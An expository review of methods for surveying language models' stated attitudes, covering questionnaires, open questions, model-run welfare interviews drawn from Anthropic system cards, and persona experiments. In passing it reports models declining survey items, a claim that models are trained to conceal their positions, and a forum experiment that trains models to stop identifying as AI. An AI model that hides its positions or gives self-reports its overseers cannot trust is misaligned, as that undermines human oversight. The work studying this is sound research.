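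The average can also be small because different models shift in opposite directions. Other work has found much larger effects. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which had models answer as members of demographic groups, reversing the scale changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost one full step on a five-point scale. The shift favoured later options in every group. To correct for this, the researchers used the reversed order for half of the samples, which cancels the bias in the average as long as it is equally strong in both directions.

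On some of AuAu's questionnaires, answers to items meant to measure the same attitude did not correlate, so a total score may also combine unrelated things. A model choosing at random would score 44.7 percent on the closed questions, so a score near that level could mean either moderate authoritarianism or no consistent position. Researchers can distinguish the two only by looking at the individual answers.

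### Worldviews in eight models

Lopez-Sola and colleagues used closed questions to study models' beliefs about reality, morality and human nature. They tested eight models from six companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Each model answered two questionnaires ten times per condition, with one item per call and no memory of earlier answers.

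The first questionnaire, the Primals Inventory, has 18 statements about whether the world is safe, enticing and alive, plus an overall scale for whether it is good. "Alive" means that events have a purpose and that the universe has intentions. Answers are scored from 0 to 5, and the human norms come from 5,171 people. The models scored below the human average on all four scales, with the largest gap on Alive and the smallest on Enticing. Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on every scale except Alive.

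The ratings were steady. A single model's scores varied less between administrations than average scores varied between models. When the researchers paraphrased all 18 items, the new scale scores correlated with the old at .99 and differed by 0.15 points on average. But many of the paraphrases were very close to the originals ("On the whole, the world is a dangerous place" became "Taken overall, the world is a dangerous place"), so the check covers only light rewording.

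The options also stayed in one order, from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree". The biases described above can affect some scales more than others. Safe has three statements in each direction, while Alive has four that count towards a living world and one that counts against it. If a model's answers shifted half a point towards disagreement on every item, its Alive score would fall by 0.3 and its Safe score would not change. Such a shift could therefore explain part of the large gap on Alive, but not the gap on Safe.

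The researchers also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with its post-trained version. The base model scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and the post-trained model scored significantly lower on all three. They suggest that training a model to anticipate harm may lead it to describe the world as more dangerous. One pair of models isn't enough to establish this, and the base model received its items in a different format.

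The second questionnaire has 42 questions, such as whether free will is real and where morality comes from, covering 119 positions. It has no human norms. The researchers shuffled the options on every call and recorded how often each model chose each position. For 53 of the 119 positions, either all eight models chose the position every time or none ever did. In their shared answers, the models described political and economic systems as unjust, people as equal and interdependent, and life as worth affirming. They disagreed on whether morality has a source beyond humanity and whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge. Only DeepSeek and Qwen put the community's interests ahead of the individual's.

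The 53 unanimous positions represent fewer than 53 shared views, because when all models give the same answer to a two-option question, the option they all chose and the option they all rejected each count as a unanimous position. Some questions also steer models strongly toward one answer. In one, the alternative to tolerating people with different values is that "such people are to be punished or changed". The question about political systems has options for fair, systematically unfair and patternless, but none for a system that is fair only in some respects.

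To check whether the questionnaire could tell models apart, the researchers measured how often answers to the same question differed between two administrations. Answers differed 13 percent of the time on average when both administrations used the same model, compared with 22 percent when they used different models. Every model differed from itself less often than from the others. But the same-model rate ranged from 5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so one administration of DeepSeek would poorly predict the answers in the next.

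They then repeated both questionnaires after a prompt or a conversation. Four prompts were single sentences that assigned an identity, such as "You are a philosopher." A fifth was a 171-word text built on contemplative ideas, including mindfulness and boundless care. For the conversations, two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages on any subject, and the researchers placed the finished dialogue before each item.

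| Condition | Models | Primals Inventory | Worldview questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 8 | No effect on any scale | Fewest changes, along with the philosopher |
| Philosopher | 8 | No effect on any scale | Towards a spiritual dimension to reality |
| Tax accountant | 8 | Small shifts | Towards hierarchical authority and putting human needs before nature |
| Tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes | 7 | Less good and safe, more alive | Most changes of the four identities, especially on moral and social questions |
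| Contemplative text | 8 | Safer and more alive | More than half of the positions moved, towards relative truth, determinism and a conscious nature |
| Dialogue with a copy of itself | 6 | Higher on all four scales | Towards relative truth and morality, determinism and a conscious nature; away from mechanistic explanation |

Even in the baseline for the worldview questions, every question came with a system prompt telling the model that it was responding to a philosophical survey. The answers therefore show what positions the assistant states when told it is answering a survey.

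The contemplative text presents a view of the world, and the largest shifts were towards that view, so those results mostly show that the models followed the text. The shifts after the dialogues are harder to explain this way, because nobody told the models what to discuss. The instruction that opened each dialogue had some effect alone, but the dialogue added to it. In 21 of the 30 dialogues, the copies came to use spiritual or meditative language with each other, a tendency that Anthropic had earlier reported in Claude. Scores on most of the Primals Inventory's scales also rose after the other nine. But the worldview results rest on one dialogue per model, so they could partly reflect what those dialogues happened to contain.

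Two models declined under specific conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the identity of a tax evader's accountant in all 173 recorded replies, leaving only seven models in that condition, but it answered every item under the other three identities. Claude Haiku 4.5, which took part only in the dialogues, answered all 42 worldview questions when asked without a preceding dialogue and declined all 42 when its own dialogue was in context. Its stated reason was that the format would force it to sound certain about contested questions. The paper's main text says that Haiku declined both questionnaires, but the detailed account in the appendix supports only the refusal of the worldview questions after a dialogue. A study that dropped these cases would have missed that a preceding conversation can determine whether a model answers at all.

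Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that they used instruments designed for people and that answers depend on how items are worded and presented. Their human norms come from volunteers, mostly American and English-speaking, so a difference between the models and that sample doesn't establish a difference from people in general. The eight models don't represent all language models, and because they share training data and methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent respondents. Lopez-Sola and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the answers correspond to anything inside the models that guides behaviour elsewhere.

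### Placing models on a map of countries

In June 2026, *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, which researchers have used to compare attitudes in more than 100 countries, and placed the models on the survey's cultural map. One axis runs from concern with economic and physical security to tolerance and self-expression, and the other from traditional and religious values to secular ones. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash lay further towards self-expression than Sweden. It also reports that every model was on that half of the map except Talkie, whose developers trained it only on texts published before 1931. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that the questions were in English and that GPT models came out more secular than Japan, the most secular country.

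A model placed "beyond Sweden" may be less extreme than that sounds, because a country's place on the map is an average over people who disagree. Suppose 80 percent of Swedes accept a statement and 20 percent reject it. Sweden scores 0.8, and a model that always accepts the statement scores 1, even though most Swedes gave the same answer. Models that give the same answer every time will tend to land at the edges of such a map even if their answers are common. Comparing the model with the full spread of answers in each country would show how many people share its position.

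The choice of questions also matters. Grok 4.2 was the most conservative model in *The Economist*'s test, and the only one to deny that stricter control of gun purchases could make the United States safer. Yet Il Post reports that when *The Washington Post* asked chatbots a different set of political questions, Grok gave left-leaning answers 40 percent of the time and right-leaning ones 33 percent. Both results can be correct, since the most conservative of 25 models can still lean slightly left overall.

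## Asking open questions and holding interviews

A closed item records which option a model picked, but not why, or whether it would have taken a side without a list. An open question lets the model answer in its own words. Suppose a model writes that compulsory voting makes sense where turnout is very low, as long as voters may hand in a blank ballot, though it is unsure how much the law would change. On a rating scale, that answer would probably have become "agree", losing its reason, condition and hedge. A second model might also pick "agree" but on the grounds that voting is a civic duty, which is a rather different position.

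Open answers are harder to code consistently than multiple-choice answers. One coder might count the blank-ballot answer as support and another as balance, whereas two people rarely disagree about which option a model picked. Open answers are also longer, so they cost more to produce, and they may stray from the topic.

### What models write when they can decline to choose

Röttger and colleagues argued for open questions in their 2024 study of the Political Compass Test. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four options. To see how models respond without such prompts, they gave ten models the 62 propositions and the options, but no instruction to choose. Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions never picked an option. A version of Mistral 7B picked one most often, but still gave no choice about a quarter of the time.

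Two of the researchers then read 100 of the answers that had not picked an option. In 95 percent, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, but 63 percent argued both sides, 22 percent argued one side, and only 6 percent refused to answer. A study using only closed questions would have discarded all of these answers as invalid, including those that argued one side.

The researchers also tried to force a choice with increasing pressure, ending with the claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Both GPT-4 versions still almost never chose. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the threats began. A forced answer therefore depends partly on how a model reacts to pressure, which is unrelated to the topic.

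For the comparison with free writing, they asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts on the same propositions. These prompts still told the model to take a clear stance, so the experiment shows the effect of the format, not what a model would write if free to stay neutral. The majority answer reversed on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, always from agreement to disagreement.

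The one-way pattern of reversals suggests that at least part of the effect is a general tendency to agree with multiple-choice items, to disagree in free writing, or both. If the free texts had only revealed different political views, some reversals should have gone the other way. This affects how to read the study's finding that free answers were more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions. A model that disagrees more with everything will appear to move right if more of the affected propositions have left-wing wording.

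Free-text answers were only somewhat more stable than multiple-choice ones. Across ten wordings of the request, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 13 of the 62 propositions, compared with 23 in the multiple-choice form. For Mistral, the figures were 10 and 14. Röttger and colleagues warn that this improvement may come from the models' tendency to disagree in free text. Open questions therefore need several wordings, as closed ones do.

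### Established survey items with free answers

The Political Compass Test is a weak basis for such comparisons, because its makers have published little about how they developed it. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) added political items from the World Values Survey to the test, for 89 statements in all. They used each statement in its original form, reworded, and reversed to express the opposite political view. They asked about each version in ten ways, nine of which allowed a free answer, and ran every combination three times on 11 models, which produced 88,110 answers.

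A classifier labelled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For each political side, the researchers took the share of answers that agreed with that side's statements and subtracted the share that disagreed. The overall score is:

bias = (score on right-wing statements − score on left-wing statements) / 2

The result runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model scores 0.5 on left-wing statements and −0.3 on right-wing ones, its bias is −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both and gets a bias of 0, so agreement bias does not count as a political leaning.

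No model scored as clearly right-wing, and post-trained models were further left than their base versions. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 well to the left. The wording of the prompt also affected the scores, especially for base models. The base version of Llama 2 7B appeared moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to respond. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 changed the scores more than the other wordings did, and in no consistent direction. All 11 models are old, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

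One of the study's examples shows why the reasons in an open answer are worth reading. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support. It also agreed that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. Faulborn and colleagues present these as opposite responses and attribute the difference to the wording of the items. But the model's first answer was about people who turn down available work and its second was about poverty, healthcare and education, so someone could hold both views.

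The classifier agreed well with human labels only after the researchers dropped every answer it labelled with less than 90 percent confidence, about a third of the data. The dropped answers were probably mostly hedged or mixed, since those are the hardest to label. If so, the remaining answers make the models look more decided than they were.

### Asking for work instead of opinions

Most people ask chatbots to write things rather than to rate propositions, and the text may lean one way even when nobody asked for an opinion. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measures this with prompts based on real use. Its source is 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations, filtered for those about politics. These yielded 212 issues, such as AI regulation, and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about". The templates keep the users' original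 spelling, including errors such as "poeem". Combining each template with a neutral, a positive and a negative phrasing of each issue gives about 2.49 million prompts.

The researchers ran eight models on 1,000 of the templates, with five responses to each prompt, so each model produced 5,000 texts per neutrally phrased issue. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, then labelled every text, including its own, as only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. The Swedish writing study described earlier used the same kinds of labels.

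On more than 70 percent of the 212 issues, at least half of each model's texts had the same label. GPT-4o mini reached this level on 180 issues, leaning positive on 67, neutral on 69 and negative on 44. Some of the negative leanings are expected, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies such as white supremacy. The models were also very similar. They date from 2024, so these counts are for an earlier generation.

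IssueBench measures the stance of the text that a user receives. A poem that dwells on the benefits of AI regulation counts as positive whether or not the model would endorse regulation when asked. This is the right measure for someone worried about what millions of users read, but it shows less directly where the default assistant stands, because a request for a speech or an essay can itself encourage a one-sided text.

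In *PRISM* (2024), Azzopardi and Moshfeghi use writing tasks for a different purpose. They argue that developers have trained models to conceal their positions, and that asking indirectly gets around this. The model writes an essay on each statement, and a rater judges how far the essay agrees with the statement. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi later used the same method to map models' political range.

They tested 21 models on the Political Compass Test, and the average refusal rate fell from 13 percent with direct questions to 1 percent with essays. They conclude that the essays give a more accurate estimate of the models' leanings. Two of the models show why that does not quite follow:

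| Model | Direct question: refused | Direct question: neutral | Essay: refused | Essay: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 83% | 9% | 1% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 29% | 34% | 0% | 4% |

Claude 2.1 mostly replaced its refusals with balanced essays, while GPT-4 took sides in nearly all of its essays. The essays may have uncovered a leaning that GPT-4 had hidden, or GPT-4 may have had a policy of not volunteering opinions and treated an essay as a task that called for an argument. The data cannot distinguish these explanations. Across the 21 models, scores from the two methods correlated at 0.83 on the economic axis and 0.56 on the social one, so the methods overlap but are not interchangeable. A profile should report results from both methods, because a model's reluctance to give an opinion when asked is also part of how it presents itself.

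### An automated interview, step by step

An essay is a single answer, but in an interview the next question depends on the last reply, so the interviewer can ask what a vague phrase meant or raise an objection to see whether the model keeps its position. Interviewing by hand is slow, and AI developers have begun to use one model to interview another.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains a detailed example. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model. This one includes a "model welfare" assessment of how the model might be faring if it has interests that matter morally. To study the model's statements about its own situation, Anthropic chose 17 aspects of that situation that might be cause for concern (the appendix lists 18), including its lack of long-term memory, abusive users and its lack of input into its own training.

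Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed Mythos Preview about 50 times on each topic, or roughly 850 times in all. Anthropic instructed Opus to vary its style, persona and follow-up questions. One opening question was "How do you feel about your lack of long-horizon memory?" At the end of each interview, Mythos Preview had to state its considered view, suggest a change that might improve its situation, and rate its sentiment and its uncertainty on seven-point scales. Anthropic reports only opinions that appeared in most of the interviews on a topic.

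The closing ratings add closed questions to an open interview, so a researcher can compare each number with the explanation the model has already given. Anthropic had a language model judge rate the sentiment and uncertainty in the transcripts, and its ratings correlated highly with the interviewed model's own.

Mythos Preview rated its sentiment as mildly negative in 43.2 percent of answers, neutral in 20.9 percent and mildly positive in 33.8 percent. The other 2.1 percent were stronger ratings in either direction. These figures combine very different topics. The model was consistently negative about abusive users and about having no say in its training, but it described serving people as a good thing. The 43.2 percent therefore depends on which topics Anthropic chose, and including more topics like serving people would have lowered it.

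The judge also rated how consistent the model's closing statements were across interviews on the same topic. The average was above 8, a score that Anthropic defines as "Highly consistent". The model's answers on some topics varied more than this average suggests. The model was sometimes neutral and sometimes negative about its lack of input into how Anthropic deploys it. It denied being a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally) when it was neutral, and appealed to consent when it was negative. A closed item would have recorded the two ratings but not the change of argument behind them.

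The model expressed high uncertainty about its moral status in every interview, and in 83 percent it warned that its reports might be unreliable because they came from training. When the interviewer asked why that was a worry, 96 percent of its explanations mentioned Anthropic's interest in shaping what it says. Its closing statements were often very long and consisted mostly of these caveats. This could have raised the consistency score, because two statements that share several paragraphs of caveats resemble each other even if their conclusions differ.

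Anthropic left the hedges out of its topic-by-topic summaries, calling them excessive. Researchers can define in the codebook whether a hedge counts as part of a position, but the choice has a large effect here. The summary for abusive users is that the model would like to be able to end the conversation, but when the hedges are included, much of the answer is about whether anyone should trust that request.

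### Interviewers who lead the model

An interviewer can produce an opinion by hinting at the answer it expects. To measure this, Anthropic ran two further sets of interviews, one with an interviewer that steered towards positive answers and one that steered towards negative answers. The measure is a simple difference:

leading gap = average sentiment with a positive interviewer − average sentiment with a negative interviewer

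A gap of 0 would mean the steering had no effect on the average. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was "somewhat swayed" but usually kept its core position, and that it objected when the interviewer seemed too biased. Newer Claude models were less susceptible than older ones.

The test needs interviewers that lead in both directions. If Anthropic had used only a negative interviewer and the ratings had come out negative, nobody could have told whether the interviewer had steered the model or the model usually answers that way. Even with both interviewers, a small gap between the two sets of ratings could mean either that the model is stating a settled position or that it has learned to recognise leading questions and give a standard reply.

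Counting repeated phrases can reveal standard replies. When asked single questions about its situation, Claude Opus 4.6 began 54 percent of its answers with "This is a question I". No five-word sequence appeared in more than 8 percent of answers from the newer Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was therefore not simply repeating a fixed text, although it could still have expressed one trained position in many different wordings.

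### Interviews conducted by people

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no information about its circumstances in the automated interviews, and the model sometimes argued from false assumptions. For example, it asked for a memory feature that users could control, which many deployed versions of Claude already have. Anthropic therefore held three manual interviews in which the model could ask a researcher questions and read technical papers, a draft of the system card, and internal documents about its development.

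In all three conversations, the model described its overall attitude as broadly positive. This is compatible with the mildly negative ratings from the automated interviews, which asked about potential problems one at a time. Someone can dislike a job's hours and pay and still be glad to have it. The model's estimates of the probability that it is a moral patient ranged from 5 to 40 percent, a wide spread given that the conversations had similar backgrounds.

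A model given the draft report as background knows what its developer has concluded, so its agreement with most of those conclusions is weak evidence for them. Its disagreement is more informative, as when Mythos Preview objected to the word "excessive" and defended its hedging as a fair expression of uncertainty. Anthropic also ended each interview by asking whether the model shared the concerns raised in the other two interviews. This helps identify common concerns, but it also prompted some of the agreement between interviews.

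Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that studies AI sentience and welfare, conducted 259 manual interviews with two earlier versions of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's published summary, the model was much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on these subjects. It often used the language of experience and then qualified it, typically with the phrase "something that functions like". When asked whether it was conscious, it expressed uncertainty, but when pressed for a definite answer, it usually gave a qualified yes. A profile should record both answers and note which came after pressure, because a study that kept only the first would code the model as undecided and one that kept only the last would code it as claiming consciousness.

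Eleos AI also found that the model consistently wished it hedged less, whereas in Anthropic's manual interviews the model defended its hedging. These positions are in tension but not strictly incompatible, since a person can think their doubts are justified and still want to voice them less often. The model versions also differed. Still, a researcher who saw only one set of interviews would have gotten a misleadingly simple answer.

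The interviewer's approach can also influence which subjects come up. A clinical psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version of the model, using methods from psychodynamic therapy, and identified its main concerns as aloneness, uncertainty about its identity and a compulsion to earn its worth. The recurring themes in the automated interviews were consent, autonomy and relationships with users. Both lists include a concern with connection, but the rest of each list fits the questions its interviewer was likely to ask.

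### What the design controls

| Possible source of error | How Anthropic dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Chance variation between conversations | About 50 interviews per topic |
| The interviewer's style and choice of follow-ups | Instructions to vary both |
| Steering by the interviewer | Interviewers that led in opposite directions |
| The model's ignorance of its situation | Three interviews with extensive background material |
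| The choice of topics | Anthropic chose every topic in the automated interviews |
| Habits shared by interviewer and respondent | Not varied: both were Claude models |
| Errors by the judge | A comparison with the model's own ratings; the account of the interviews does not name the judge |

The most serious gap is that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the same developer and probably learned similar ways of talking about themselves. An interviewer with those habits may accept a familiar hedge as a complete answer where an outsider would have asked another question. Varying the interviewer's persona does not solve this, because the same model plays every persona. The leading test does not solve it either, because both interviewers could share the blind spot.

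Researchers could test for this by having models from several companies conduct the same interviews and asking people to code a sample of the transcripts. If the answers depended on which company's model did the interviewing, the original results would partly reflect Claude interviewing Claude. Eleos AI's interviews partly address this problem, because people from outside Anthropic asked the questions.

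An outside interviewer cannot remove the effects of training on the answers, though. Eleos AI found that the model's statements closely matched the section on Claude's nature in its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Interviewers from different organisations could therefore hear the same answers because the model had learned them. In *Fable and Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Mythos Preview told Anthropic's welfare team that the company's assessments could not be trusted. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Robert Long of Eleos AI described such self-reports as noisy and easy to manipulate, though still a good starting point for some purposes. Training is less of an obstacle to profiling stated positions, since a position trained into a model is still one it states. It matters when someone treats the interviews as independent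 evidence of what lies behind the statements.

### How the method changed within two months

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, keeps the basic design but changes most of its parts. Claude Opus 4.7 now conducted the interviews, about 40 on each of 33 opening questions. The new list also includes questions about the model's beliefs, such as whether it is conscious. Anthropic asked for a sentiment rating only where a question concerned a potentially negative aspect of the model's situation.

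The card also introduces a way to compare what models say, not just how positive they sound. Anthropic extracted the distinct claims from each interview and calculated how often each model made each claim. The distance between two models is the average difference between these rates:

distance = average over all claims of |rate for model A − rate for model B|

Opus 4.8, for example, expressed concern that its values came from training in 91 percent of interviews and Mythos Preview in 92 percent, so that claim adds almost nothing to the distance between them. Two models with the same average sentiment can be far apart on this measure if they give different reasons. One weakness is that the distance depends on how finely the extraction divides an answer, since an opinion split into five claims counts five times.

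With the new questions, the leading gap, meaning how far a slanted interviewer could shift a model's sentiment, was 0.35 points on the seven-point scale for Opus 4.8 and more than 0.9 for every earlier model in the comparison. Opus 4.8's average sentiment was 4.44, where 4 is neutral, and Opus 4.7's was 4.60. This difference of 0.16 is less than half the leading gap for Opus 4.8 and less than a fifth of the gap for Opus 4.7, so comparing the averages is reasonable only because both models faced the same kind of interviewer.

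Consistency scores from different cards are not directly comparable. Opus 4.8 averaged 7.97 out of 10, and Anthropic describes it as the most consistent model it evaluated, although Mythos Preview had scored above 8 in its own card. The questions and the interviewer had changed between the two cards, and so had the description of a score of 8, which now meant "essentially the same position". Tracking a model family over time therefore requires running the new interviews on the older models too.

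According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic followed similar procedures in its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5. He reports that the model's raw scores were close to those of Mythos Preview and that the framing of the questions affected it more than it affected Opus 4.8.

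## How assigned personas change the answers

An instruction as short as "You are a libertarian columnist" can reverse a model's answer on compulsory voting. To find out what in the instruction caused the change, a researcher needs many personas that differ in known ways, and control prompts that give the model little or no character to play.

### Choosing the attributes

Personas usually vary by occupation, nationality, politics, temperament, and whether the character is a human or an AI. Which of these attributes matter depends on the topic. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave four models personas that differed in age, gender, ideology, social class, nationality and personality. Ideology and personality were the best predictors of the models' moral judgments. In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026), De Duro, Franchino and Stella had nine models fill in wellbeing questionnaires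 as randomly generated characters. Demographic details, above all family income, helped predict a character's satisfaction with life but were almost useless for predicting its depression score. The character's assigned level of neuroticism predicted depression much better. Testing the attributes on a few topics first shows which ones are worth keeping.

The researcher also has to decide how much detail to give the persona. *More Is Not More* (2026) uses five levels. The first is "You are a helpful assistant." The second gives only a role, such as an elementary school teacher. The third describes a named person with an age, race and city, the fourth adds more demographic details, and the fifth includes a biography of about 150 words. Only the system prompt changes, and the user's message is always the bare question. Other studies would do well to copy this, because putting a persona in the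 question also changes the question. But the more detailed prompts are also longer, so a difference between levels could come from the detail or the length.

### Crossing them

Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer a question about compulsory voting as a left-wing Australian and then as a right-wing American. If the answers differ, the cause could be politics or nationality, since Australia already has compulsory voting. The researcher can separate the two effects by crossing the attributes, which means running every combination. This table shows invented average attitudes, from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support).

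| | Australian | American |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right-wing | 0.9 | −1.3 |

The left-wing personas average 1.0 and the right-wing ones −0.2, a difference of 1.2. Nationality makes a larger difference of 1.6, with the Australian personas averaging 1.2 and the American ones −0.4. The gap between left and right is also three times as large for the Americans (1.8) as for the Australians (0.6). A researcher who tested only the left-wing Australian and the right-wing American would have found a gap of 2.8, but couldn't have told how much of it came from politics and how much from nationality.

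Adding two occupations (nurse and accountant) and two temperaments (blunt and cautious) gives 16 combinations, or cells. Temperament is worth including because it may change how firmly a persona states a view without changing the view. With four control prompts, the eight versions of a closed item described earlier and ten answers to each version, the total for one model and one topic is:

(2 × 2 × 2 × 2 + 4) × 8 × 10 = 1,600 answers

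If that is too many, the researcher can run half of the 16 cells, chosen so that every pairing of two attribute values occurs equally often. This cuts the total to 960 and still gives the average effect of each attribute, as long as no three attributes interact strongly.

With more attributes, testing every combination becomes impractical, and researchers can draw the values at random instead. Ardebili and Stella (2026) built a corpus called Cognitive Digital Shadows this way in *Mapping how LLMs debate societal issues when shadowing human personality traits*. It contains 190,000 texts by 19 models on four topics: COVID vaccines, fake content on social media, the gender gap in science, and stereotypes in science and technology. For each text, a program chose a topic and one of two modes at random. In the human mode, the model received a persona with 17 attributes, including religion, education,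 city, social media use and personality scores. In the AI mode, it received only the topic and an instruction to answer as a language model. In both modes, it had to write an opinion of 250 to 500 words and a summary of its reasoning.

Drawing attributes at random works well for comparing one attribute at a time. Each model wrote roughly 1,250 persona texts per topic, so a researcher can compare all the religious personas with all the non-religious ones and expect the other attributes to roughly balance out. The exceptions are occupation, which the program made depend on education, and migration status, which it made depend on the city. A difference between two occupations could therefore be due to education. Specific combinations of attributes quickly become rare. A search of the corpus for male Christian students in Bari who identified as men and wrote about vaccines found 55 texts, about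 three per model. Ardebili and Stella warn against reading differences in the corpus as causal effects unless a study isolates the attribute.

The two modes are also hard to compare. The human mode supplies a long biography and asks for the persona's tone, while the AI mode does neither, so differences between their texts can't be attributed solely to the persona being human. The AI mode also differs somewhat from the default assistant, because its prompt assigns a role and requires a fixed data format. The corpus provides data for a study of stated positions, but the published checks test only whether the texts stay on topic and don't compare attitudes between the modes.

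### Three explanations for a shift

When a persona changes an answer, the model may be portraying the views it presumes such a character would have. It may also have dropped the default assistant's reluctance to give opinions, since a character is free to have them. Or it may have reacted to the wording or length of the prompt, in which case a different description of the same character would have changed the answer.

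Four control prompts help tell these apart. The first has no persona. The second has an empty persona, as long as the real ones but with no information ("You are a person. You live in a place and spend your days doing various things…"). The third describes in detail a character unrelated to the topic, such as a beekeeper who restores clocks. The fourth is the empty persona with "an AI system" in place of "a person", which isolates the effect of the persona being human. The table gives invented results for the first three controls and one real persona.

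| Prompt | Support | Opposition | Balance or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Empty persona | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Beekeeper | 49% | 20% | 31% |
| Right-wing American | 10% | 70% | 20% |

When the prompt says only that the model is a person, the model mostly stops declining to take a side, but its lean hardly changes. Among the answers that take a side, the share in favour is 67 percent without a persona and 71 percent with this empty one. Support minus opposition rises from 5 points to 30, mainly because more answers take a side. The beekeeper persona's answers match the empty persona's, so vivid detail alone adds nothing.

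The right-wing American persona scores −60, which is 65 points below the default assistant and 90 points below the empty persona. The 90-point gap is the better estimate of how much the character's details contribute. A study without an empty persona would have underestimated their effect, because the model also became less reserved when given a persona, and that moved its answers in the opposite direction.

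To test whether wording matters, the researcher writes each persona, including the empty one, in two or three ways. If one version of the empty persona produces 30 percent balanced answers and another produces 85 percent, something in the phrasing causes the difference. If all versions produce similar results, the model is probably responding to being given a character.

Even when a persona's details clearly cause the shift in answers, the answers show the views the model presumes such a person holds, and these can be too consistent. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared the persona answers of 28 models with those of real respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitude questions. The personas' opinions were much more closely related to one another than people's were, judged partly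 by how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying dimension could explain. A real conservative may well favour gun control or distrust big business, but a model playing one is more likely to give the whole expected set of answers. In a crossed design, this probably makes politics appear to affect answers more than it would among real people.

An informal experiment posted on an online forum suggests that a model's political positions can shift as its answers become less reserved. The experimenter trained small Mistral and Llama models to stop identifying as AI, without telling them what to be instead. GPT-5.4 mini scored their answers to about 200 questions about identity, and most of the reward was for not sounding like an AI. Mistral's persona became a Catholic woman, usually an immigrant or the child of immigrants. Llama took on the personas of various outdoorsy, working-class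 Americans. On 35 questions about politics and society, both models answered more directly than before, and their answers were more progressive on most topics.

The experiment can't establish whether the assistant's reserve was hiding a progressive lean. The model could have adopted views it associated with the new characters. Training also partly rewarded the model for being engaging, which could have encouraged opinionated answers whatever character it adopted. GPT-5.4 mini scored both the training answers and the political ones. Because training changes the model itself, the results may not carry over to personas assigned in a prompt. Training another copy to be engaging while it still identified as an AI would test at least one of these explanations.

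### 200,000 personas on the political compass

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) studied personas on a much larger scale. Seven open-weight models answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 synthetic characters, such as an athletics coach from Sri Lanka or a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. The models then repeated the test with the same characters, once with the label "left-libertarian" added and once with "right-authoritarian". The three rounds produced more than 260 million answers.

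Without the labels, most answers put the personas in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. The personas of Qwen2.5 7B reached 14 percent of the compass and those of Llama 3.1 70B reached 49 percent. Larger models covered more ground than smaller ones from the same family, although Llama 3.1 8B (35 percent) nearly matched Qwen2.5 72B (37 percent). A model can cover more of the compass without its typical persona moving farther. Llama 3.1 70B covered more than the 8B version, but its personas were slightly closer to their average position (1.45 points away, compared with 1.52). The additional coverage presumably came from a minority of personas with extreme answers.

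The labels affected some models much more than others. This table gives the average shift for five of the seven models, on axes that run from −10 to 10. Positive numbers mean a move to the right on economics or towards authority on social questions.

| Model | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
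| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

In the larger models, opposite labels moved the answers in opposite directions on both axes, as expected if the models were portraying the views the labels describe. The right-authoritarian label had the larger effect, probably because most personas already gave left-libertarian answers without a label.

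Three of the four small models moved to the right on economics under both the "left-libertarian" and "right-authoritarian" labels. Qwen2.5 7B moved further right under the "left-libertarian" label. One possible cause is the word "libertarian", which in American usage often means support for free markets. A small model may have given it more weight than "left". Replacing "left-libertarian" with "left-wing and opposed to strong state authority" would test this.

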